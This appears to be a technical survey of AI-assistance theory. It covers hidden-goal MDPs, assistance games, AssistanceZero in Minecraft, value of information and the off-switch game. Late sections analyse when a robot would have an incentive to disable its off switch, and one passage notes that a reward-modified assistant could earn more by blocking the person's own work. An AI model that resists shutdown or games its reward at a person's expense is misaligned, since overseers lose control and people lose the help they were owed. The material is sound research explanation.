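In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied a more abstract form of the problem, the hidden-goal MDP. A person draws a goal at the start and keeps it. The person and the assistant then take turns, and either may pass. The assistant sees everything except the goal and has a model of how the person behaves under each goal. That behaviour need not be sensible. The assistant tries to maximise their total shared reward.

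They proved that deciding whether an assistant can achieve a given average reward is PSPACE-complete, even when the effect of every action is certain. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody knows how to solve them in polynomial time.

The proof turns a puzzle known to be hard into an assistance problem. The puzzle is a logical formula of many clauses, with variables that two sides set in turn. In the assistance problem, the person secretly picks one clause as the goal and sets their own variables by coin flips. The assistant sets the other variables and earns 1 point if the secret clause is true. It can guarantee the point only by making every clause true however the coins land, so deciding whether it can guarantee the point means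 solving the puzzle.

In this construction, the person's moves reveal nothing about the goal until the end, and the only difficulty is finding actions that serve every goal at once. Hedging can therefore be hard, although moving a hand forward is an easy case. Fern and colleagues call the problems in the proof pathological and expect real people to reveal far more about their goals.

### Help that a person can refuse

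In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) looked for a restricted problem in which a simple assistant would do well. In their helper-action model, each of the person's actions has a matching helper action. Their main example is a doorman in a grid of rooms. The person has to open a door before walking through it, and the assistant may open one door in advance. If the person is willing to use that door, they walk through without having to open it. Otherwise, they open another door and are no worse off than if the assistant had done nothing.

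Optimal help remains PSPACE-complete even here. But Fern and Tadepalli also analysed a greedy assistant that never plans ahead. It keeps a list of the goals that the person's actions have not yet ruled out, weights each by its original probability, and offers whatever help suits the greatest total weight. They measured its regret, meaning the reward it misses compared with an assistant that has known the goal from the start. In this model, regret is simply the number of offers the person refuses. Its expected value satisfies

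expected refusals ≤ Σ P(g) × log₂(1 / P(g))

The right-hand side is the entropy of the goals before the task begins. For two equally likely cups it is 1 bit, so the person refuses at most one offer on average, however long the task lasts. For 226 equally likely folders on a computer it is 7.8 bits. If one of two goals has a probability of 0.9, it is 0.47 bits.

The bound holds because every refusal removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the refused offer suited goals with at least half the weight, all of those goals drop out, because a person with any of them would have accepted. If it suited less than half, the action the person took also suits less than half, because the assistant chose the offer that suited the most weight. Only goals that fit the person's action survive. After *n* refusals, the remaining weight is at most 1/2ⁿ. It always includes the true goal, so *n* can't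 exceed log₂(1 / P(true goal)), and averaging this limit over the goals gives the entropy.

Without information about which goals are common, an assistant can treat them all as equally likely. The number of refused offers will then never exceed log₂ of the number of goals, which means at most seven for the 226 folders. No assistant could do much better in general. Fern and Tadepalli showed that in a branching task where each step is a coin toss between two halves of the remaining goals, any assistant will on average have at least half that limit in refusals.

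The guarantee rests on strong assumptions about the person. They must be competent without help, accept every offer that suits their goal, never take an action that doesn't suit it, and lose nothing by refusing an offer. The two-cup example breaks several of these assumptions. The person points to the wrong cup 30% of the time, so no input ever rules out a cup, and the proof relies on ruling out goals. Wrong help also wastes 20 seconds. The result fits suggestions and shortcuts much better than a robot arm that carries the person's hand along.

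In experiments by Fern and colleagues, this kind of help, which users could refuse, worked well. Twelve people playing the doorman game needed 51% to 55% fewer actions with the assistant, depending on the version. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. Fern and colleagues also simulated a user looking for folders, with an assistant that revised its three suggestions after every click. The simulated user needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 with an existing folder predictor and about 2.6 with the Windows default.

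### The cost of expecting the answer for free

An assistant that uses hindsight optimization never acts in order to learn the goal, because the method assumes the goal will be known after the next step. It won't ask a question or move the hand to a place where the person's next push would reveal more about the goal.

In the two-cup example, suppose the assistant must either commit for good or wait 1 second for another input, with no way to hedge. Hindsight optimization values waiting at 10 − 1 = 9 seconds whatever the belief, because it assumes the assistant will give the right help a second later. Committing is worth 30p − 20, which exceeds 9 only when p is above 0.967, so the assistant waits for four net inputs, which are just enough to pass that level. By the earlier calculation, this rule is worth −0.3 seconds, which is worse than having no assistant, while the best rule is worth 1.9.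 A two-second question that settled the matter would be worth 8 seconds, but the assistant would never ask it because it values waiting at 9.

The example puts the method at a disadvantage because committing is a single irreversible step. An arm that moves a little at a time can turn back, so it has no large decision to postpone.

A similar effect may explain a result in a cooking game that Fern and colleagues also ran with 12 people. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients for one of eight recipes. One version valued each action as if it would know the recipe from then on and help perfectly. This gave it less reason to help early, and it waited until one recipe was much more likely than the others. The other version assumed that it would act once and leave the rest to the person. It stepped in sooner and saved people 64% of their actions, compared with 54% for the first version.

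Javdani and colleagues reply that the assistant doesn't need to seek information because the person keeps supplying it. Someone steering a robot arm pushes the joystick all the time, and the assistant can update its belief about the goal from each push without doing anything extra. In earlier robotics work where information also arrived continually, QMDP had performed about as well as methods that gather information deliberately. They add that people would probably find it frustrating to have to answer the robot's queries, and that an assistant that never probes will never work against the person just to see how they react.

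Fern and colleagues used simulated people to test how much planning ahead would add. In the doorman game, looking three steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but it also raised the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the cooking game, planning ahead raised the saving from 63.8% to 64.6% at best. The simulated people behaved exactly as the planner's model predicted, which should have favoured planning, so these small gains are decent evidence that planning ahead adds little in tasks like these.

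Aronson and Admoni put the reply in mathematical form. They considered two goals, a finite set of actions and a noisily rational person with β = 1, helped by hindsight optimization. Let Rmin be the smallest loss from any action other than the best one, Rmax the largest such loss, and N the number of actions. Once Rmin is large enough for the assistant to copy the best action whenever the person shows it, the expected loss is at most

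Rmax / (1 + exp(Rmin) / (N − 1))

With five actions and Rmax twice Rmin, the limit is about 1.0 when Rmin is 3 and 0.12 when Rmin is 6. Higher stakes reduce the expected loss because, under this model, the chance that the person fails to show the right action falls exponentially.

The proof depends on people becoming more accurate as mistakes become more serious. That seems plausible for someone who is careless when mistakes matter little, but much less plausible when the errors come from a tremor or from saliva in a sip-and-puff straw, since those don't decrease when a mistake would do more harm. The result also assumes that the person can show the assistant the best action, which modal control often prevents.

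Other researchers have dropped the assumption that the robot will get information about the person's goal without having to seek it. *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy* (2019) describes a framework in which the robot sometimes moves to states where the person's inputs will reveal more about their goal, and trades this off against progress on the task.

### What hedging does to the decision to commit

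An assistant can hedge while it waits to commit to one goal, and hedging changes how long it should wait.

In the two-cup example, each further input has so far delayed the person by 1 second. Suppose that both cups lie ahead and the assistant moves the hand forward while it watches. Most of each second is now useful progress, so each input delays the person by only, say, 0.2 seconds. Everything else stays the same.

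| Net inputs required | Belief at commitment | Value if each input costs 1 second | Value if each input costs 0.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0.967 | −0.3 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 0.986 | −2.6 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 0.994 | −5.0 | 6.9 |

With hedging, the best point to commit moves from two net inputs to four, where the belief is 0.967, and the time saved rises from 1.9 seconds to about 7.2 of a possible 10. (Five net inputs are almost exactly as good.) If the assistant hedged but still committed at two net inputs, it would save 4.7 seconds, so only about half of the gain comes from losing less time while waiting. The other 2.5 seconds come from waiting longer to gather more evidence, which cuts the share of wrong commitments from 15.5% to 3.3%.

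Hedging also makes the false assumption behind hindsight optimization much less harmful. With hedging, the method's estimate of the value of waiting is 9.8 seconds, and the assistant commits only above a belief of 0.993, which takes six net inputs. That is still too late, but the assistant saves 6.9 seconds, only 0.3 less than with the best rule. Without hedging, the same assumption reduced the time saved by 2.2 seconds and made a useful assistant slightly harmful. Hindsight optimization suits tasks in which the assistant can do something useful for every likely goal during most of the time that the goal is unclear.

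That time runs out as the hand gets closer. Reaching a lead of four net inputs takes 9.3 inputs on average, and the forward stretch may be shorter than that. If it lasts for only the first four inputs, and each later input adds 1 second of delay again, the best plan is to wait at a lead of two while the hand is still moving forward, commit if the lead reaches three, and commit at two once the stretch ends. This plan saves about 4.6 seconds. It can't be implemented with a fixed confidence threshold, because the right threshold depends on how much shared motion is left.

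These figures assume that the person sends the same signals whether or not the hand is already moving. Javdani and colleagues also model the person as steering as if there were no assistance. Yet some of their participants adapted to the help, and one never pushed towards the objects because the robot was already going that way. If a person stops sending the inputs that every goal requires and sends only those specific to their own, each push may carry more information about the goal than the model assumes. Javdani's doctoral thesis, *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* (2017), extended the framework to learn how people's behaviour changes when they have help, and to take that change into account when choosing what to do.

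## Treating help as a game in which the person also signals

A person who knows that an assistant is watching can choose their inputs to influence what it infers. For example, someone who wants the left cup might push left before the arm needs to turn, so that the assistant can identify the cup sooner. An assistant that expects people to do this can draw a stronger conclusion from the early push. Waiting, blending and hedging all leave out this possibility, because they treat a person's inputs as evidence that doesn't depend on what the assistant does.

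*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice mathematically by making the person a player who makes their own decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's reward function from their behaviour. It is cooperative here because the person gains when the assistant becomes more helpful, which, according to *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), gives them a reason to act informatively. Later papers mostly call this an assistance game.

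### The rules

An assistance game has the following parts:

- a set of states of the world
- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible goals, written θ
- a reward R(state, person's action, assistant's action; θ), which both players receive
- a starting distribution over states and goals, which both players know
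- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and goal, and only the person sees the goal. At each step, the person and the assistant both see the state, act, receive the same reward, and see each other's action. An optimal pair of policies maximises the expected discounted total reward.

These rules don't require the person to teach or the assistant to learn. Both do so when it increases their shared reward, because a well-informed assistant can help more. The assistant also doesn't adopt the person's goal as a desire of its own. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that watches someone get up in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but should not end up wanting coffee itself.

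The hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues is closely related, but it treats the person as part of the environment, with a fixed way of acting for each goal. A person modeled this way can reveal a goal by accident but has no reason to signal it.

### From two players to one planner

Games in which each player has private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen. The general problem is NEXP-complete, and algorithms for it can take doubly exponential time. Assistance games are easier because the only private fact is the goal, which the person learns once, at the start.

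Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator. At each step the coordinator sees what both players can see, but not the goal. It gives the assistant an action and the person a rule, such as "push left if you want the left cup and right if you want the right one". This turns the game into a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state consists of a world state and a goal. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief, not on the rest of the history.

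The difficulty moves to the number of rules the coordinator must choose among, where each rule assigns the person an action for every possible goal. If the person has five possible actions, there are 25 rules for two goals and almost 10 million for ten. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor without losing optimality by using the fact that the person has full information. The method also dropped the assumption that the person is rational. It made larger games solvable, and in these the simulated person taught the robot, which got more reward by interpreting the person's actions as teaching.

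The problem simplifies further if the assistant treats the person's behaviour as fixed. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the best assistant for a given model of the person then means solving an ordinary POMDP, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) recount in *AssistanceZero*. The solution is a single policy, so learning the goal and helping with it are no longer separate stages. Traditional reward learning first estimates what the person wants and then acts on the estimate. A single policy can act immediately on what is already clear and postpone only the decisions that need the missing information.

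For example, when helping to build a house, an assistant needs to know very little about the design to dig the foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations. Suppose 20 foundation blocks are the same in every likely design, 10 decorations differ, and the person's own building makes the design clear after 20 steps. An assistant that waits until the design is clear finishes its 30 blocks at step 50, while one that digs the foundation as it watches finishes at step 30. This is the hedged help of the previous section, but here it follows from solving the problem rather than from a separate rule.

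### Why the best performance can be a poor lesson

Many learning systems assume that people demonstrate a task by doing it as well as they can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this can be the wrong way to demonstrate, even when the assistant expects it.

In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

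A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to them and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert working alone makes two staples. The robot then infers only that θ is below 0.5. The average over that range is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Giving up 0.02 at the start therefore gains 4.1 later. Making one of each is better for anyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55, whereas an expert working alone does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

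A simulated navigation task gave a similar result. The person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the task, and the robot then collected reward alone from a random starting square. An expert drove straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator who took the robot's learning into account also visited the second-best area. Robots taught this way lost less reward than those taught by the expert across 500 random reward functions.

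The robots did best when they assumed the person's behaviour was moderately noisy. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing from the route, while one that assumed perfect behaviour could not distinguish between the many reward functions that predicted the same route.

The two-cup example shows how much each side gains from teaching. Suppose the person can give more careful inputs, which point to the right cup 90% of the time instead of 70% but take 2 seconds each instead of 1. The assistant's best rule is still to commit at a lead of two when inputs are ordinary, but to commit after the first input when they are careful. The table gives the average number of seconds saved.

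| | Assistant commits at a lead of two | Assistant commits after one input |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Careful inputs | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Taking care helps whichever assistant the person has, but the assistant gains much less by expecting it. If the assistant commits after one input, the pair saves another 0.2 seconds when the person is careful but loses the whole 1.9 seconds when the person is not. With these numbers, an assistant that does not model the person as teaching it still gets nearly all the benefit.

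An optimal pair of policies is the best the person and the assistant could do if they agreed on a plan before the person learned the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that designers can't program a person to follow such a plan, and they leave open how two independent players would arrive at one.

### Reading actions as deliberate signals

Players can reach a shared plan without an agreement if each reasons about how the other reasons. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, divide this reasoning into four levels and illustrate them with a person and a robot building one of two Tetris shapes.

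A person and a robot are building either a low shape or a tall one from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth, and the pair earns 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one. Suppose the person wants the low shape, but the robot initially gives that goal a probability of only 0.2.

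A person at level 0 (H0) works as if alone. They place the third block at the side if they want the low shape, but if they want the tall shape, they have two equally good moves and pick each half the time.

At level 1 is a robot that assumes it is watching such a person (R1). This is the literal observer of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. When it sees a block go to the side, the likelihoods are 1 for the low shape and 1/2 for the tall one, so a belief *b* in the low shape rises to

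b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

A belief of 0.2 in the low shape becomes 1/3. The robot still considers the tall shape twice as likely, so it completes that shape by putting the last block on top. If the person had put the third block on top instead, the robot would have ruled out the low shape and added a block at the side, which also makes the tall shape. Whenever the robot's initial belief in the low shape is below 1/3, the person has no move that leads to it.

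Unlike in the two-cup example, a higher β does not help here, because the doubt comes from a tie between two moves. If the true goal has *k* equally good moves, its rival has *m*, and the observed move is among the best for both, the literal belief can rise no higher than mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). With *m* = 4 and *k* = 1, a belief of 0.2 could rise to at most 0.5. This limit is higher when the rival goal has more equally good moves, but it is always below 1.

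At level 2 is a pedagogic person (H2), who predicts how the literal robot will respond and chooses accordingly. This person assumes that the robot is slightly noisy. With a β of 1 for the robot, it answers a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The pair can then expect these scores:

| Person's goal | Third block at the side | Third block on top |
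|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

The options are no longer tied for someone who wants the tall shape. They now prefer to build upwards, because that leaves the robot less uncertain about what to do next.

The pragmatic robot at level 3 (R3) assumes that it is watching a pedagogic person. Such a person would have built upwards if they wanted the tall shape, so a block at the side must mean the low shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot's belief in the low shape rises from 0.2 to 1 in a single step. The robot then finishes the low shape by adding the last block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the resulting signalling code to a Schelling focal point, a solution that people converge on without discussing it, such as noon as a default meeting time.

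The robot can be certain only if the person exploits even small advantages. In the table, someone who wants the tall shape gains only 0.44 points by building upwards. If the person's β is 1, the pragmatic robot's belief reaches 0.31, below the literal ceiling. It reaches 0.71 if β is 5 and 0.95 if β is 10. The robot builds the low shape only if β is above about 2.7.

The β required of the person rises steeply as the imagined literal robot becomes more precise. A more precise robot almost never answers a side block with another one, so the person has almost nothing to gain from either choice. If the literal robot's β is 5, the person's β must exceed about 20. If the robot's β is 10, the person's must exceed about 550. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this growth is exponential whenever the starting belief is below 1/3. A designer cannot choose how rational the person is, but can avoid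 the problem by giving the imagined robot a low β.

### When one step is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if it meets two conditions. The pedagogic person's best moves for each goal must not overlap with those for any other goal, and the pair must still earn as much as it would have if the robot had known the goal from the start. They prove that in such a game, one round of this reasoning gives fully rational players an optimal pair of policies for the whole task, so levels 4 and 5 would not improve the result.

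Hindsight optimization plans as if the robot will know the goal after one step. This assumption is false in general but true in these games, so the robot can plan with it. An algorithm can check both conditions and find the signals in time proportional to the product of the number of goals, the number of actions available to the person and the number available to the robot.

The office-supplies game fails the second condition, since the person with θ = 0.49 had to give up 0.02 to send the signal. Block building fails the first condition at the start, because every shape begins with a single block, so the first move carries no information.

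Some joystick tasks come close to satisfying both. Suppose two cups are 40 cm ahead, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right, and the joystick accepts one direction at a time. A person steering alone has to cover 70 cm in total, in any order. If switching direction takes no extra time or effort, neither does starting sideways, and it shows at once which cup the person wants. Yet people in the studies that Aronson and Admoni drew on tended to move forward first, which in this example wouldn't show which cup they wanted.

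In the title, "corrigible" means that the person can steer the robot towards any goal. From any starting belief, the person can get the pragmatic robot to build either shape, but the literal robot, starting from a moderate belief of 0.2, will build the tall shape whatever the person does. This sense of the word is narrower than the more common one in AI safety, where a corrigible system doesn't resist people who try to correct it or switch it off. The off-switch game in the next section deals with that broader sense.

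Critics have argued that pragmatic robots are more sensitive to wrong assumptions about whether the person means to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, and so gives them more control, whether or not its model is accurate. That control is useful only to people who use the code. If 80% of people want the tall shape and those people keep choosing at random, a robot that is certain of its pragmatic reading builds the right shape 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the literal robot. The published evidence consists of proofs and calculated curves for ideal players, so it can't show whether the people a robot meets would use the code.

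### An assistant for 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses

Assistance games in earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. The building area has 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types (counting air). The person sees a blueprint of the finished house, but the assistant sees only the blocks in place and what the person does. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

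Placing a correct block gains as much as placing a wrong one loses, so the one-shot rule is to place a block whenever the assistant is more than 50% sure it belongs there.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy towards whatever earned more reward. PPO easily learned to build known houses, but when only the person knew the house, it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, the assistant's guesses were mostly wrong, so the clearest pattern in the rewards was that placing blocks lost points. The rest of the signal was noisy, because the shared reward also depended on the person's moves and a sensible guess could still turn out wrong. PPO had to learn both to predict the house and to act on that prediction from these rewards alone.

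Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, together with other changes, helped slightly. But the assistant was then no longer playing an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could earn more reward by keeping the person from placing blocks and placing them itself.

AssistanceZero separates learning to predict from learning to act. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching through future moves. That search requires the next state and reward for each move. An assistant has neither, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with four outputs: the likely block type at each position in the finished house, the person's likely next action, the value of the current situation, and a policy for the assistant.

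The program chooses a move by simulating possible futures. It tries an action for the assistant, draws an action for the person from the network's prediction, works out the resulting blocks, and scores the step by its average reward over the predicted houses. It repeats this many times and favours the actions that score well. During training, the goal predictor learns from the actual blueprint, so even moves that lost points provide a clear training signal.

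The program can calculate the expected reward of any move from 11,000 numbers, ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, because the score counts each block separately. It therefore never has to list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated person on houses that were not in the training data:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
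|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best modified version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The simulated person needed 21% fewer actions and still got more of the house built. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so AssistanceZero's advantage did not come from using more computation on each move. But without the network's memory of earlier steps, the assistant contributed nothing to the house, which makes sense if most of the evidence about the goal lies in the person's earlier actions.

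These figures depend on how the simulated person behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person with real players, who completed 42% of a house in five minutes. Two models that only maximised reward, one of which approximated the noisily rational person, completed 96% and 97% in that time and predicted people's actions badly. Models that only imitated recorded players predicted actions well but built too slowly, and the best predictor completed 17%. With some planning added, that model completed 44%. When this last model played the person, an AssistanceZero assistant cut building actions from 245 to 179. Two assistants trained by imitation, in ways that resemble how companies train coding and chat assistants, cut them only to 240 and 241.

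They then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times, the first time for practice. The other four rounds came in a balanced order: alone, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player who couldn't see the blueprint. Participants didn't know which assistant they had.

People needed fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants particularly liked how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

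This is the best evidence so far that an assistant can act usefully under a very large goal set without first identifying the goal, but it is weaker evidence for the teaching half of the theory. The model of the person stayed fixed while the assistant trained, so the simulated person never learned to signal in ways this assistant would understand. A person would also break a misplaced block just to build the house correctly, whether or not they meant to signal anything.

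### Learning a shared code by trial and error

Two players who start without a code could also learn one over many rounds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for this. In each of *T* rounds, the person has a goal, which may change from round to round, and takes one action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

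A pair of rules says what the person does for each goal and how the assistant responds to each action. Assistance regret compares the players' total reward with what the best fixed pair of rules would have earned over the same rounds:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward earned)

The algorithms achieve their guarantee with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Their regret grows more slowly than *T*, so the average regret shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the players are guaranteed at least 63% of the best average reward.

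Trying every pair of rules is impractical, since even ten goals, four actions for the person and five for the assistant give about 655 million pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by treating the assistant's rule as a menu. Each action the person can take brings a fixed response, and the person picks the action and response that best suit the current goal. Adding an item improves a long menu less than a short one. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and efficient methods can get within a factor of 1 − 1/e of their maximum.

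No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The proof uses games in which the person's actions serve only as signals. Suppose there are three signals and a hundred possible responses, each of which satisfies some of the goals. Choosing what the signals should mean is then the same as choosing the three responses that together satisfy the most goals. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the maximum is NP-hard. The limit applies to the worst case as the game grows. In a game as small as the two-cup example, a computer can check every pair of rules.

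Efficient search would be enough if one program controlled both players. When the players learn separately, they need different algorithms. The person's algorithm computes a good pair of rules and rarely changes it. The assistant's algorithm keeps a separate record for each action the person can take and adapts quickly when the old response stops earning reward. Together, the two algorithms achieve regret that grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

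The rate improves to √T if the players agree beforehand on a code in which strings of the person's actions stand for whole rules. The person can then spell out a new rule, so the assistant doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. Cutting the average regret per round to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds at the slower rate and 100 times as many at the faster one. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

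The assistant in this model observes the reward after every round. A robot arm would have to learn after each reach how well its help had suited the person, perhaps from a button press. The person and the arm could use this feedback to develop a code over weeks of use, but it arrives too late to help with the current reach. Each player also takes only one action per round, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long tasks with a single goal as an open problem. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a fairly elaborate optimisation algorithm.

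The guarantee also requires the sequence of goals to be independent of how the players behave. If goals can change in response to earlier rounds, then in the worst case, with three goals and two signals, the players average at least one sixth of a point per round less than the best fixed pair, however long they play.

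## Asking, proposing and prompting clearer signals

The assistant can also seek information about the person's goal, rather than rely only on the signals the person happens to send or, in an assistance game, chooses to send. It can ask which cup the person wants, propose one and let the person refuse, or move the arm to a place where the person's next push will show more clearly which cup they want. All of these take some of the person's time or attention, so the assistant has to weigh that against what it would learn.

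### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much better the assistant expects to do if it learns something before it decides:

value of information = Σ P(answer) × V(belief after the answer) − V(belief now)

Here V is the most the assistant can expect to achieve from a belief without asking. The assistant should ask if the value of information outweighs the burden of asking. The value of information is never negative, because the assistant can ignore the answer. But it is zero if no possible answer would change what the assistant does, however uncertain the assistant is.

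In the two-cup example, an answer that is certain to be right lets the assistant save the full 10 seconds. At the start, the best rule for watching and committing saves 1.9 seconds on average, so the answer adds 8.1 seconds. Once the person has made two more inputs toward one side than the other, acting immediately saves 5.3 seconds, so the answer adds only 4.7 seconds.

| Net inputs to one side | Belief in that cup | Best value without asking (seconds) | Highest price worth paying for a certain answer (seconds) |
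|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

These limits assume that the assistant must ask now or not at all. If it can ask later, the limit after two net inputs falls to 3.8 seconds, because the assistant can wait for one more input and ask only if that input points the other way. At the start, being able to ask later doesn't change the limit.

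Answers can be wrong because people mishear, reply without thinking, or use a speech recogniser that makes mistakes. If answers are right 90% of the time, the most time worth spending on a question falls from 8.1 to 5.1 seconds at the start, and from 4.7 to 2.4 seconds after two net inputs. An answer that is right only 70% of the time is as informative as one more joystick input, and is worth 1.0 second at the start and 0.7 seconds after two net inputs.

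When an assistant asks repeatedly, it should be willing to spend even less time on each question, because each one can make the next more annoying. Suppose that a question now adds half a second of irritation to each of ten later questions. The assistant should add those 5 seconds to the time the question itself takes. At the start, it should then ask only if the question itself takes at most 3.1 seconds, and after two net inputs it shouldn't ask even if the question takes no time. Horvitz's thresholds for asking also depend on how annoying a question is, but they apply to each decision separately and leave out this effect on later questions.

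### Proposing an action and accepting a refusal

The assistant can announce what it is about to do and give the person a chance to stop it, instead of asking an open question. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed this choice to address a more serious worry, that a capable machine might stop people from switching it off.

In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

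A person who always decides correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the expected value of max(U, 0), while a robot that decides alone can get at most max(expected U, 0). The first is never smaller:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The person can keep the good cases and reject the bad ones, whereas the robot has to accept or reject them all together. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot considers both a positive and a negative U possible.

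At a belief of 0.70 in the left cup, acting unasked is worth 1 second on average. If the person can veto the action without effort or error, proposing it is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 seconds. That also beats watching for more inputs, worth 2.9, unless the proposal itself takes more than 4.1 seconds. (With only two cups, a refusal also shows that the person wants the other one. An assistant that could then help with that cup would save the full 10.)

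A robot that reasons this way has no incentive to disable its off switch, because it treats a press as evidence that the action was bad for the person. If it treated the press as a random event, it would gain nothing by leaving the switch in place. The robot is corrigible, in the AI-safety sense, because it is uncertain about what people want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of evidence in this game. If it had another source, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

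### When the person makes mistakes

The result also weakens if the person makes poor decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of the car's behavior, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

They worked out the trade-off for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of proposing over the robot's best alternative is

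σ² × (average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U) − |μ| × P(person overrules the robot)

The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decision depends strongly on U. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. A confident robot therefore gains little from consulting someone who makes many mistakes, and may do worse than if it had not consulted them.

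Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any belief and any pattern of errors. The value of a proposal becomes

P(good) × P(approve if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(approve if bad) × average loss

where "good" and "bad" describe the proposed action. In the two-cup example at a belief of 0.70, suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. The proposal is then worth 7 − 13e seconds, which is more than the 1 second from acting unasked as long as e is below 46%. The limit is much stricter when the assistant is confident:

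| Belief in the leading cup | Acting unasked (seconds) | Proposing, with a faultless veto (seconds) | Error rate above which acting unasked is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 0.845 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 27% |
| 0.927 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 14% |
| 0.967 | 9.0 | 9.7 | 6% |

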